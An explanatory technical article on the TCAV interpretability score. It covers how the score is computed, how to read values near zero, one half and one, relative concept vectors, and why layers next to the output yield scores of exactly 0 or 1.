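# The TCAV score and how to read values near zero or one

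## How is a TCAV score computed?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) tests whether a concept that people can name influences the output of a trained neural network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using the example of a network that classifies photographs, the class "zebra" and the concept "striped". For each pair of class and concept, TCAV gives a score between 0 and 1. In this example, the score is roughly the share of zebra photographs for which a nudge towards "striped" inside the network would raise its output for "zebra".

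Earlier methods for explaining image networks mostly worked with pixels. A saliency map marks each pixel of a photograph according to how strongly the output for a class responds to it. Kim and colleagues objected that each map covers a single picture, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. They also objected that users cannot choose what a map shows. It may highlight a cat's ears, but a user cannot use it to test the effect of ears specifically. TCAV lets the user choose the concept and gives a result for a whole class, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. The concept does not have to be one of the network's own classes. Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, gender and race on two widely used image networks, neither of which had those concepts among its class labels.

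### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A classification network takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list a layer produces for one input is that input's activation at that layer. In image networks, the list is often arranged as a grid with several numbers at each position, and TCAV flattens this grid into a single list. For example, a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers each becomes a list of 100,352 numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that each photograph is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction in this space, as on a map, is a way to move from one point toward another.

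At the end the network produces one raw number for each class, the logit. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the zebra logit rises and the other logits stay put, the probability of "zebra" rises too. (The condition about the other logits looks like pedantry here, but it matters further down.)

For a chosen layer and class, the part of the network after that layer is a function that takes an activation and returns the class's logit. The gradient of this function is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that number alone increases slightly. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used in training. The slope in any direction is the dot product of the gradient and a vector of length one in that direction, which is found by multiplying the two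 entry by entry and adding the products. The gradient usually differs from one activation to another, so the slope in the same direction can differ between two photographs of zebras.

### From examples to a direction

The method still needs a direction that represents "striped". No single entry in the activation has that label, so the analyst defines the concept with examples, such as photographs of striped cloth, fences and shirts. The examples need not be numerous or come from the network's training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine. The analyst also gathers reference examples, usually random photographs. Using examples of other concepts instead gives a relative CAV.

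The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. For an activation $a$, the classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant, and assigns $a$ to the concept if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary (its normal vector) and points toward the concept's side. A step along $w$ raises the result more than a step of the same length in any other direction, so the analyst takes $w$ as the direction of the concept.

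The concept activation vector (CAV) is this normal vector scaled to length one. For example, weights of (3, 4) have length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

There are several ways to compute a CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) explain in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide margin on either side. They concentrate on logistic regression, which the official repository also offers. A simpler method uses no classifier and subtracts the mean activation of the reference examples from the mean activation of the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which this was about 46 times faster on average. These methods can give different vectors for the same photographs, so talking about "the" CAV for stripes is a little misleading.

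It is good practice to test the classifier on examples it has not seen. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), a study of networks that detect skin cancer, held back a quarter of each set for this. High accuracy means that the activations at this layer contain enough information to tell striped things from others. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the zebra logit depends on that information, because later layers could discard it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, therefore distinguish the classifier's accuracy, which bears on whether the network encodes the concept, from the next step of the procedure, which bears on whether the network uses it.

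### From a direction to a score

Take one zebra photograph and its activation at the chosen layer. Shift the activation a tiny distance along the CAV and let the rest of the network compute the zebra logit from the shifted activation. The rate at which the logit changes is the concept sensitivity of that photograph:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

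Here $C$ is the concept, $k$ the class, $l$ the layer and $x$ the input. The part of the network up to layer $l$ is $f_l$, so $f_l(x)$ is the activation. The part after layer $l$ is $h_{l,k}$, which takes an activation and returns the logit of class $k$. The CAV is $v_C^l$, the step length is $\epsilon$, and the gradient is $\nabla h_{l,k}$.

The fraction in the middle is the definition. Software computes the expression on the right, which equals the fraction wherever the function is smooth. This avoids taking the step, since each photograph requires only one forward pass through the network, one backward pass to layer $l$ to get the gradient, and a dot product. The step is a change to the activations, not the photograph, and there is no guarantee that any real photograph would produce the shifted activation.

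Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* explains the sign of the sensitivity geometrically. The sensitivity is positive if the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, negative if the angle is greater, and zero if the angle is exactly 90 degrees or the gradient is zero.

The last step is to count. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's examples whose concept sensitivity is greater than zero:

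$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$, and the vertical bars mean the number of members in a set. Kim and colleagues define $X_k$ by the label, so a photograph labeled "zebra" belongs to the zebra set even if the network classifies it as a horse. Schnoor and colleagues equivalently treat the score as an average in which each example contributes a 1 if its sensitivity is positive and a 0 otherwise.

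### A calculation with ten examples

An invented network that is small enough to work through by hand shows how the pieces fit. Suppose that the chosen layer produces only two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and that the logit of the class is

$$h(a_1, a_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2).$$

ReLU, which most image networks use in some form, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of the logit with respect to $a_1$ is therefore 2 where $a_1$ is positive and 0 where it is negative. The slope with respect to $a_2$ is −1 where $a_2$ is positive and 0 where it is negative. In this example, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8).

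An example with activation (3, 1) has a logit of 6 − 1 = 5. A step of length 0.01 along the CAV moves the activation to (3.006, 1.008), where the logit is 6.012 − 1.008 = 5.004. The logit rises by 0.004 over a distance of 0.01, a rate of 0.4. The gradient at this point is (2, −1), and its dot product with the CAV gives the same rate with less work: 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Ten examples of the class might divide up as follows.

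| Number of examples | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Gradient | Concept sensitivity | Counted? | Sensitivity with the CAV reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | positive | positive | (2, −1) | +0.4 | yes | −0.4 |
| 3 | positive | negative | (2, 0) | +1.2 | yes | −1.2 |
| 2 | negative | positive | (0, −1) | −0.8 | no | +0.8 |
| 1 | negative | negative | (0, 0) | 0 | no | 0 |

Seven of the ten sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.7. A step along the CAV increases both $a_1$ and $a_2$. Increasing $a_1$ raises the network's output and increasing $a_2$ lowers it, so the sign of each example's sensitivity depends on which of the two ReLUs is active.

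### Signs, exact zeros and reversed vectors

The four examples at +0.4 and the three at +1.2 count equally because the formula uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If the sensitivity of those three were 0.001, or 1,000, the score would still be 0.7. Kim and colleagues point this out and add that one could use a different measure that takes the size into account. For the same reason, the length of the CAV doesn't affect the score. If the analyst had forgotten to divide by the length and used (3, 4), the sensitivities would have been five times as large, but the same seven would have been positive.

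In the tenth example, both ReLUs are off, so the logit does not respond to a small step in any direction and the sensitivity is exactly zero. The formula counts only sensitivities greater than zero, so it leaves out this example along with the two whose logit falls. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score treats zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity. A score of 0.7 therefore does not imply that the concept works against the class in the other 30% of cases. In this calculation, it does so in 20% and has no effect in the remaining 10%. If both ReLUs were off for all ten examples, the score would be 0, the same as if the concept had lowered the logit every time.

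Concept sensitivity measures only the effect of very small steps along the CAV, so a larger step can change the logit even when the sensitivity is zero. If the tenth example sits at (−1, −2), a step of length 2 along the CAV takes it to (0.2, −0.4), where the first ReLU is on and the logit has risen from 0 to 0.4.

What happens if the CAV points the other way? This is what an analyst gets by exchanging the concept examples and the reference examples. Every sensitivity changes its sign, as in the last column of the table, and the count of positives goes from seven to two. The new score is 0.2. One might have expected 0.3, but the example with the exact zero is positive under neither version. In general, if $z$ is the share of examples with a sensitivity of exactly zero,

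$$\mathrm{TCAV}(-v) = 1 - \mathrm{TCAV}(v) - z,$$

which here is 1 − 0.7 − 0.1.

Real output shows the same relation. Captum, an open-source library of interpretability methods for the neural network framework PyTorch, can treat each of two sets of examples as a concept and report a score for each. The sample classifier on the library's reference page, *Concept-based Interpretability*, does this by storing the weights twice, once with the sign reversed. Captum's tutorial *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset* applies this to GoogLeNet, an image network, with 50 photographs of zebras, 120 photographs of striped things and random sets of 120 photographs. Two random sets and three layers make six pairs of scores. Four of the pairs are 1.00 for stripes and 0.00 for the random set. The other two are 0.98 and 0.02, which correspond to 49 zebra photographs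 and 1. Each pair adds up to one, so none of the 50 photographs had a sensitivity of exactly zero.

The tutorial's two scores add up to one because no directional derivative is exactly zero. Since the first score is high, the second would be low whatever the random photographs contained. The tutorial presents a plot of both scores as evidence that zebra images are very sensitive to stripes "as opposed to any random concept", but this overstates what the plot shows, because only the first score provides evidence. Anyone who mixes up the order of the two sets will also report 0.02 instead of 0.98.

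### What has to be fixed before there is a score

"The TCAV score of stripes" is shorthand, because for a given network, a score is specific to one class, one layer, one CAV and one set of class examples. In Xplique, another interpretability library, users supply all of these explicitly. They first provide a model and a layer, and then a set of samples, the index of a class and a CAV.

An analyst who switches from zebras to horses can keep the same CAV, because nothing in its construction refers to a class. Only the gradients and photographs need to be replaced. An analyst who changes the layer has to redo almost everything, including the CAV, because the activations at the new layer are different lists of numbers, often of a different length.

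The score depends on the set of class examples as well as on the network and the CAV. If the analyst in the calculation above had happened to collect only the seven examples in which $a_1$ is positive, the score would have been 1 with the same network and CAV.

The score can depend just as strongly on the CAV. Turning the vector (0.6, 0.8) by about 21 degrees, to (0.28, 0.96), changes the sensitivity of the four examples with both numbers positive from +0.4 to −0.4. The score drops from 0.7 to 0.3, though both vectors point towards higher values of both numbers and either might be taken as the direction of the concept. These numbers are invented, but *Concept activation vectors* (2025), a mathematical study of these vectors, warns that the score may depend strongly on the CAV, which in turn depends on how it is computed and on the "rather arbitrary" choice of reference data. This is why analysts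 repeat the calculation with fresh reference examples and apply a significance test to the resulting scores.

### How current software defines the score

The formula has hardly changed since 2018. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) restates it in the same form, and Xplique, Captum and the newer library PyTorch Concepts (documented under *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*) all compute the fraction of examples with a positive dot product. Captum's source code checks whether the value is strictly greater than 0.0, so an exact zero doesn't count as positive there either.

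The quantity whose sign is taken can vary. Captum uses the plain gradient by default but accepts substitutes. The zebra tutorial uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so its scores of 1.00 and 0.98 are not quite the quantity in the formula.

According to PyTorch Concepts, the official TCAV implementation differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss rather than the logit. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the class. Its gradient points in the direction that lowers that probability, according to a comment in the function, which is reproduced in the PyTorch forum question *Gradient of activation arrays*. The code therefore counts dot products below zero. A dot product of exactly zero is still not counted.

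The two versions agree for many examples, but they can differ because a probability depends on all the logits. For example, the invented network could have a second class with the logit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)$. For the four examples with both numbers positive, a step along the CAV raises the first logit at a rate of 0.4 and the second at a rate of 0.6. The first class's probability therefore falls even though its logit rises, so these four examples now count as negative. For the three examples at +1.2, the first logit still rises faster than the second, which again rises at 0.6. The other three examples are unchanged. The score computed from the loss is 0.3, compared with 0.7 from the logit.

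Descriptions of the method tend to blur the difference between a class's logit and its probability. Xplique's documentation explains a positive derivative as an increase in the probability of the class, next to a formula that contains the logit. Aslam and colleagues write of "prediction confidence" before defining the same logit-based score. Anyone comparing scores from two papers would benefit from knowing which code produced them.

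Some software also reports a magnitude, a number that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. Captum prints one beside each score, but its reference page and source code define it differently. The reference page divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities, which would give 0.76 for the ten examples above. The source code takes the ordinary mean of the sensitivities, which would give 0.36. Of these two definitions, the tutorial's output must be using the mean, because it includes values such as 1.7528 and −1.7528, and the ratio is always between zero and one.

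## What does a score near one, one half or zero say?

### A score near one

A score near one means that for almost every example of the class, a small step along the CAV would raise the class's logit. Most paraphrases of the score add something that isn't in the formula.

Concept sensitivity measures how the network's output for a class would change if its activations moved slightly towards a concept. The calculation doesn't check whether the concept appears in a photograph, so a concept that appears in none of the class's photographs can still have a score of 1. Li, for example, says a score of 0.8 for stripes means that stripes positively influence 80% of the predictions for zebras. This could be misread as a claim that the stripes in the photographs pushed the network towards "zebra".

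A high TCAV score for stripes does not show that the network needs stripes to predict zebras, although the zebra tutorial above, Captum's *TCAV for image classification for googlenet model*, calls them "essential" because their scores are high. Kim and colleagues added a small, deliberately computed change to an image of essentially random noise, and a network classified it as a zebra with 100% confidence. The network can evidently produce a high zebra output without anything that a person would recognise as a zebra. The distribution of TCAV scores for such images also differed from the distribution for real zebras, so a score from one set of images may not apply to everything that the network classifies as a zebra.

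Several concepts can score near one for the same class, because the scores don't have to add up to one. Li reproduces an example from the official TCAV repository in which both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the significance test for zebras, while "dotted" did not. A concept can also score high for more than one class, because the same step in the concept's direction may raise the logits of both "zebra" and "horse".

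### Conflicting readings of a score near zero

A score near zero means a small step along the CAV would raise the logit for almost none of the class's examples. For the rest, the step could lower the logit or leave it unchanged. Researchers have interpreted such scores in at least three ways, which cannot all be right.

A TCAV score that stays near zero from run to run is evidence that the concept is related to the class, by the standard of Kim and colleagues' significance test, which uses 0.5 as the score of an unrelated concept. If the network did not respond to the concept at all, every sensitivity would be exactly zero and the score would be 0, but this rarely happens. If the sensitivities are tiny numbers that fall on either side of zero by accident, about half of them will be positive over many runs, and the scores will average about 0.5. A score near zero can also be read as a sign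 that the concept is irrelevant. When Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades an eye disease, they presented a low score as the expected result for a concept that doctors do not use in diagnosis.

Wenkmann and Garreau instead take a low score to indicate a "strong negative effect". "Negative" is correct if few of the sensitivities are exactly zero, but "strong" has no basis in the formula, which ignores the size of the sensitivities. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), has the same problem. It treats a score below a reference point, usually about 0.5, as negative influence, and a larger distance from that point as greater influence.

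The third reading uses only the score's distance from one half. According to the PyTorch Concepts documentation, a score far from 0.5 in either direction is a sign that the concept is relevant to the output. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) describe scores above 0.5 as positive impact and scores below 0.5 as negative impact, but they report |TCAV − 0.5| in their experiments. This measure reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the TCAV score is either 0 or 1.

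One experiment by Pahde and colleagues used artificial pictures of birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a certain wing or beak, and the other parts varied at random, so the network had to rely on the defining part. For two of three networks, the CAVs they recommend gave scores at the maximum distance of 0.5 from one half, while CAVs from ordinary classifiers did not. This is reasonable evidence that the sensitivities had consistent signs, but weaker evidence that the signs were right, because a class whose sensitivities were all wrongly negative would also get a distance of 0.5.

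The distance from one half has a more serious problem when it is used to show that a network no longer uses a concept. Pahde and colleagues brightened some of the hand X-rays in one class, trained networks to estimate age from the X-rays, and then retrained them to ignore brightness. For one network, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.37, which they count as an improvement. The original score could have been either 0.96 or 0.04. If the retraining had worked perfectly, making every sensitivity exactly zero, the score would have been 0 and the distance 0.5, the worst possible result.

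The same difficulty appears in a simple example from Pahde and colleagues. The network has two inputs with weights (1, −1), and the concept lies in the direction (1, 1), so the sensitivity is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for every example. They give 0.5 as the expected score, but their formula counts only sensitivities greater than zero, so the score is 0. The average score would be 0.5 if the analyst computed many CAVs, each slightly off the true direction, with half on each side of it.

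Schnoor and colleagues describe scores near zero in two ways. In the main text, they say such scores indicate a predominantly negative influence, though sensitivities of exactly zero affect the score in the same way as negative ones. In the appendix, they describe a score of 0 as "negligible concept influence" and add that this applies when the average sensitivity is below zero. In their model, however, an average below zero means that the concept lowers the logit, and a concept with no influence has scores that average one half. "Negligible" is probably a slip, but it would mislead a reader who consulted only the appendix.

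### Numbers that tell the cases apart

The following invented cases, each with 100 class examples, all have a score of 0 or close to it.

| Concept sensitivities | TCAV score | Share of exact zeros | Mean sensitivity | Score with the CAV reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at −0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 100 at −0.001 | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 1 |
| 100 at exactly 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 at +0.5, 96 at exactly 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | +0.02 | 0 |

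If the share of exact zeros is close to 0, a score near zero means that the logit falls for almost every example. If the share is close to 1, small steps along the CAV have no effect on most examples, perhaps because ReLUs are off or the network's response has levelled off (saturation). In the last row, the concept never lowers the logit and raises it in the few cases where it has any effect, so it would be wrong to read the score of 0.04 as a negative influence.

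The mean sensitivity distinguishes −0.8 from −0.001, but it has no fixed scale. To judge whether −0.8 is large, an analyst can compare it with the mean sensitivities for other concepts at the same layer.

Anyone who has only the scores can find the share of exact zeros by reversing the CAV, because the two scores and that share add up to one. An example output on Captum's reference page has scores of 0.58 for one concept and 0.42 for the other, so there were no exact zeros. The page also lists magnitudes of 0.6613 and 0.3387. By its definition, the positive sensitivities account for 66% of the total size. They come from 58% of the examples, so they were on average about 1.4 times as large as the negative ones.

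The zebra tutorial's pairs of scores also add up to one. If exact zeros are usually this rare, most scores near zero reflect falling logits, and Wenkmann and Garreau's reading, apart from the word "strong", is more accurate than "irrelevant". The tutorial is weak evidence that exact zeros are usually rare, because it averages gradients along a path, which makes an exact zero less likely than with a single gradient.

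Schnoor and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their modified score by counting an example with a gradient of zero as one half. Under this rule, the one exact zero among the ten examples in the previous section would have contributed 0.05, for a score of 0.75, or 0.25 with the CAV reversed. A network that did not respond to the concept at all would score 0.5 in both directions, as most people would expect.

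### A score near one half

Wenkmann and Garreau describe 0.5 both as the score of a concept with no consistent influence and as the score expected by chance from a random direction. A concept may score 0.5 because it raises the logit for half the examples and lowers it for the rest, as "red" might for a class of apples that includes red and green varieties. It may also score 0.5 because the network hardly responds to it, so the signs of its effects on the logit are noise.

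The mean of the absolute sensitivities distinguishes large sensitivities of opposite sign from small ones. It is 0.8 if 50 examples are at +0.8 and 50 at −0.8, and 0.001 if they are at +0.001 and −0.001. The ordinary mean is 0 in both cases. One can also repeat the calculation with new reference examples and track individual photographs. If the network really treats red and green apples differently, the same apples should have positive sensitivities each time. If the signs are noise, photographs will switch between positive and negative. Wenkmann and Garreau call examples prone to this "borderline points".

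A test that only compares the scores with 0.5 cannot make this distinction. If "red" raised the logit for exactly the same half of the apples in every run, each score would be 0.5, and the test of Kim and colleagues would show no significant relation between the concept and the class. So a concept that is "not significant" may still raise the logit for some members of the class and lower it for others.

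A score of 0.5 averaged over several runs can also come from runs that each score far from 0.5. If the gradients of the class examples all point in similar directions, their sensitivities will mostly have the same sign for a given CAV. A meaningless CAV might then produce 0.95 in one run and 0.05 in the next. Reporting each run's score is enough to reveal this.

Exact zeros complicate the middle of the scale too. If the sensitivity is +0.8 for 50 examples and exactly 0 for the other 50, the score is 0.5, although the concept never lowers the logit. Exact zeros also change the score that one should expect by chance. Suppose that an analyst trains a CAV on two random sets of photographs. Either set could have played the part of the concept, so the CAV and its reverse are equally likely. If $z$ is again the share of exact zeros, the average of their scores is

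$$\frac{\mathrm{TCAV}(v) + \mathrm{TCAV}(-v)}{2} = \frac{1 - z}{2}.$$

The neutral score is 0.5 only if the gradient is never exactly zero. If the gradient is zero for 40% of the examples, the neutral score is 0.3, and a score of 0.3 may look like a negative influence when there is none. LIT sensibly takes its reference point from randomly chosen data instead of assuming that it is 0.5.

### Scores from relative CAVs

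Random photographs are a convenient comparison because they have no particular content. A relative CAV uses a second concept as the comparison instead. For example, the analyst might train the classifier to separate striped things from zigzagged things, so that a step along the CAV leads towards stripes and away from zigzags.

Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because related concepts often have similar CAVs. If the analyst compares photographs of brown hair and black hair each with random photographs, both CAVs partly represent hair in general. If the analyst compares the two sets with each other instead, what they have in common largely cancels out. LIT recommends the same approach for unwanted content. For example, if all the striped examples are T-shirts, the analyst can use plain T-shirts as the comparison.

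The price is that the score no longer describes either concept alone. This is easiest to see with the simplest kind of CAV, the difference between two mean activations. Let $m_C$, $m_D$ and $m_R$ be the mean activations of concept $C$, concept $D$ and random photographs, and let $g$ be the gradient for one class example. Before any scaling, the sensitivity to the relative CAV is

$$g \cdot (m_C - m_D) = g \cdot (m_C - m_R) - g \cdot (m_D - m_R).$$

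The two terms on the right are the sensitivities to $C$ and $D$ when each is compared with random photographs. The relative score therefore counts the examples for which $C$ raises the logit more than $D$ does. Suppose that the sensitivity is 2 for stripes and 3 for zigzags in every zebra photograph. Each concept has a score of 1 against random photographs, but the score for stripes relative to zigzags is 0, because 2 − 3 is negative. It would also be 0 if the sensitivities were −3 and −2, in which case both concepts lower the logit. A relative score near zero means that the network favours the comparison concept, and it is compatible with either concept having a positive, negative or negligible effect alone. (For CAVs from trained classifiers, the equation does not hold exactly, but the ambiguity is the same.)

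A relative score near one half also supports only a limited conclusion. For a network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, LIT reports a score of about 0.91 for 28 sentences containing "acting", "actor" or "actress". It then compares sentences containing "actor" with copies that use "actress" instead, and finds no significant effect. It is reasonable to conclude that the network does not consistently favour one word over the other, but not that neither word matters, particularly as the sentences with such words scored 0.91.

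With three or more concepts, researchers usually compare each one with all the others combined. In Kim and colleagues' example of dotted, striped and meshed textures, the comparison set for stripes consists of dots and meshes. Suppose that the sensitivities against random photographs are 4 for stripes, 1 for dots and 0 for meshes, and that the three sets are equally large. The relative sensitivity for dots is then 1 minus the average of 4 and 0, or −1. Dots would score 0 even though they raise the logit, because stripes raise it more. Captum's tutorial makes this kind of comparison between stripes, zigzags and dots, and finds much higher scores for stripes. This supports a ranking of the three textures for zebras, but the low scores do not show that dots or zigzags lower the zebra logit.

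### What Kim and colleagues found in 2018

The best-known TCAV results are also relative scores. Kim and colleagues reported that, in the image networks GoogLeNet and Inception V3, stripes were important for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dog sleds. They took these results as confirming common sense. For the class "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the alternatives. This agreed with an earlier observation that pictures generated to show what a network associates with dumbbells tended to include an arm holding one.

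Other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group to "ping-pong ball". Other researchers had already noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race, and TCAV quantified it. The concepts also differed by layer. Stripes already influenced the zebra scores in earlier layers, while the racial concept had a stronger signal closer to the output.

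Relative scores suit the findings about bias better than those about importance. With photographs of men as the comparison, a high score for "female" means that for most apron photographs, moving from "male" towards "female" would raise the apron logit. A claim of gender bias is about this kind of comparison. "Red is important for fire engines" sounds like a claim about red alone, but with other colours as the comparison, a high score shows only that moving from those colours towards red would raise the logit for most fire engine photographs. The score would be high even if all colours lowered the logit and red lowered it least. That seems unlikely for fire engines, but the score doesn't rule it out.

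A high score was not always meaningful, even as a comparison. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAV failed the significance test. Among the textures whose CAVs passed, stripes were consistently the most important.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that predicts the level of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. The levels run from 0 for no disease to 4 for the most advanced form. Doctors look for different signs at different levels, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for the one sign that they do not.

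Kim and colleagues attributed that low score to irrelevance. A better explanation is that, as they write, they used relative CAVs to judge the importance of the diagnostic concepts in this study. If they compared the irrelevant concept with real signs of advanced disease, a step towards it was also a step away from those signs, and we would expect the level-4 logit to fall. The irrelevant concept could then score near zero without having any effect of its own. A comparison with random photographs, together with the share of exact zeros, would show whether it had one.

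The results for level 1, the mildest form, were less expected. Microaneurysms, which are typical of this level, had high scores, but so did HMA, a sign more common at level 2. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the network often misgraded level-1 cases as level 2, which was consistent with its sensitivity to HMA. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

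The match is suggestive, but the score alone doesn't explain the mistake. A high level-1 score for HMA means that a step towards HMA would raise the level-1 logit for most level-1 photographs, which by itself would favour the correct grade. For HMA to cause the error, the same step would have to raise the level-2 logit faster. An analyst could check this with the same photographs and CAV by computing the gradients of both logits and counting the photographs for which the level-2 logit rises more.

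## Why do layers near the output give scores of exactly zero or one?

In many image networks, only linear operations come between the last layers and the logits. The gradient at such a layer is the same for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. The ten examples in the first calculation had a score of 0.7 because two ReLUs gave them four different gradients.

### The proof and an example

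Aslam and colleagues state this as a theorem. Suppose that the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of the layer's activation $a$ plus a constant:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

The slope of the logit with respect to each number in $a$ is the matching number in $w_k$, whatever the activation is. The gradient is therefore $w_k$ for every input, and the concept sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v_C$ for every input. If this dot product is positive, every example counts. If it is negative or zero, none does. So

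$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v_C > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula no longer depends on the class examples, so an analyst could compute the score for zebras at this layer without any photographs of zebras.

If the ReLUs are removed from the invented network, the logit becomes $2a_1 - a_2$, whose gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so all ten examples have the same sensitivity to a given CAV. For the CAV (0.6, 0.8), that sensitivity is +0.4, which only four examples had before, and the score rises from 0.7 to 1. For the CAV (0.28, 0.96), about 21 degrees away, the sensitivity is −0.4, and the score falls from 0.3 to 0. The score changes from 1 to 0 where the CAV is perpendicular to the gradient, about 10 degrees from each of these two CAVs.

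A score of 1 here is not evidence of a strong influence, because all the examples give the same sign regardless of the size of the weights. To show strength at such a layer, one can report the dot product itself, which gives the same information as the score and also has a magnitude.

### Which layers the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any layer that only linear steps separate from the logits. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, the last block of convolutions produces a grid of numbers for each of many features, average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and one linear step turns the means into logits. Taking a mean is linear too, so the theorem covers the grids as well as the means. DenseNet121 applies a ReLU before the pooling, so there it covers only the means. In RoBERTa, a language network, the part that produces the logits contains a non-linear step, and Aslam and colleagues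 had to pick a layer after that step. (Software that differentiates a probability instead of the logit adds a non-linear step of its own, so the theorem does not carry over directly.)

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) had already made the same argument in an appendix to *Explaining Explainability*. They concluded that TCAV needs sensitivities that differ between examples, and left out layers with nothing non-linear after them. Aslam and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They recommend the penultimate layer as the default for studying the end of a network, because the score there requires only one dot product and no forward or backward pass for each class example. In their timings, this reduced computing time by between 13% and 32%.

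Real networks behave as the theorem predicts. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, every run at the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. Of the scores from Captum, which the study used only on last layers, 95.8% were also exactly 0 or 1. Some of the exceptions may come from vision transformers, which apply a non-linear normalisation after their last block.

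Scores of exactly zero or one are of little use for ranking concepts because many concepts tie. The study's own implementation broke ties using the cosine between the gradient and the CAV, which measures how closely their directions match. Captum doesn't provide this cosine, so ties in the Captum results were broken by the order in which the concepts were listed.

The same study trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, from which it could learn nothing about melanoma. The study defined a concept's effect as the difference between its average score and the average score of random CAVs. At the last layers, the shuffled network's largest effect was 0.90 times the typical largest effect in the melanoma networks. It should have been much smaller if extreme scores were a sign of strong influence. At the middle layers, the ratio was 0.65, which is still high. These ratios come from a single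 shuffled network, so their exact values deserve little weight, but the two kinds of network were harder to tell apart at the last layers than at the middle ones.

### Averages of zeros and ones

Analysts usually average the scores from several runs. At a linear layer, this average is the share of runs whose CAV has a positive dot product with the weights. A value of 0.7 therefore means that seven out of ten CAVs gave a score of 1, not that the concept raises the logit for 70% of the photographs.

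Aslam and colleagues, for example, trained Inception V3 to recognise blond hair and computed 30 CAVs for the concept "necktie" with support vector machines. At the last block before pooling, the average score for the class without blond hair was 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0 give these figures. All the photographs gave the same result within each run, but that result differed between runs. For ResNet-50, the mean and standard deviation at the corresponding layer were 0.967 and 0.183, which fit 29 ones and one zero. For DenseNet121, they were 0.452 and 0.340 at the last layer before pooling. That standard deviation is too small for the scores to be only zeros and ones, as expected when a ReLU follows the layer.

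Adding more concept and reference examples does not always make the score stable. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the CAV varies less as the number of examples grows, but that the sign of the sensitivity can remain random if the true sensitivity is zero. About half of the CAVs will still give a positive sensitivity and half a negative one, however little the CAVs differ. At most layers, the sign changes separately for each photograph. At a linear layer, it changes for all of them at once, so the score jumps between 0 and 1. If the true sensitivity is small but not zero, enough examples will eventually make the sign consistent.

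### Why earlier layers can come close

In layers further from the output, ReLUs make the gradient differ between examples, so scores between 0 and 1 become possible, though they may still be uncommon. This explanation follows from the definition of the score rather than from experiments.

Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over the class's examples, and write the gradient of example $i$ as $g_i = \bar g + d_i$, a shared part plus an individual part. The sensitivity splits in the same way:

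$$g_i \cdot v = \bar g \cdot v + d_i \cdot v$$

The first term is the same for every example. If its magnitude is greater than that of every example's second term, all the sensitivities have the same sign as the first term, so the score is 0 or 1, as it is at a linear layer.

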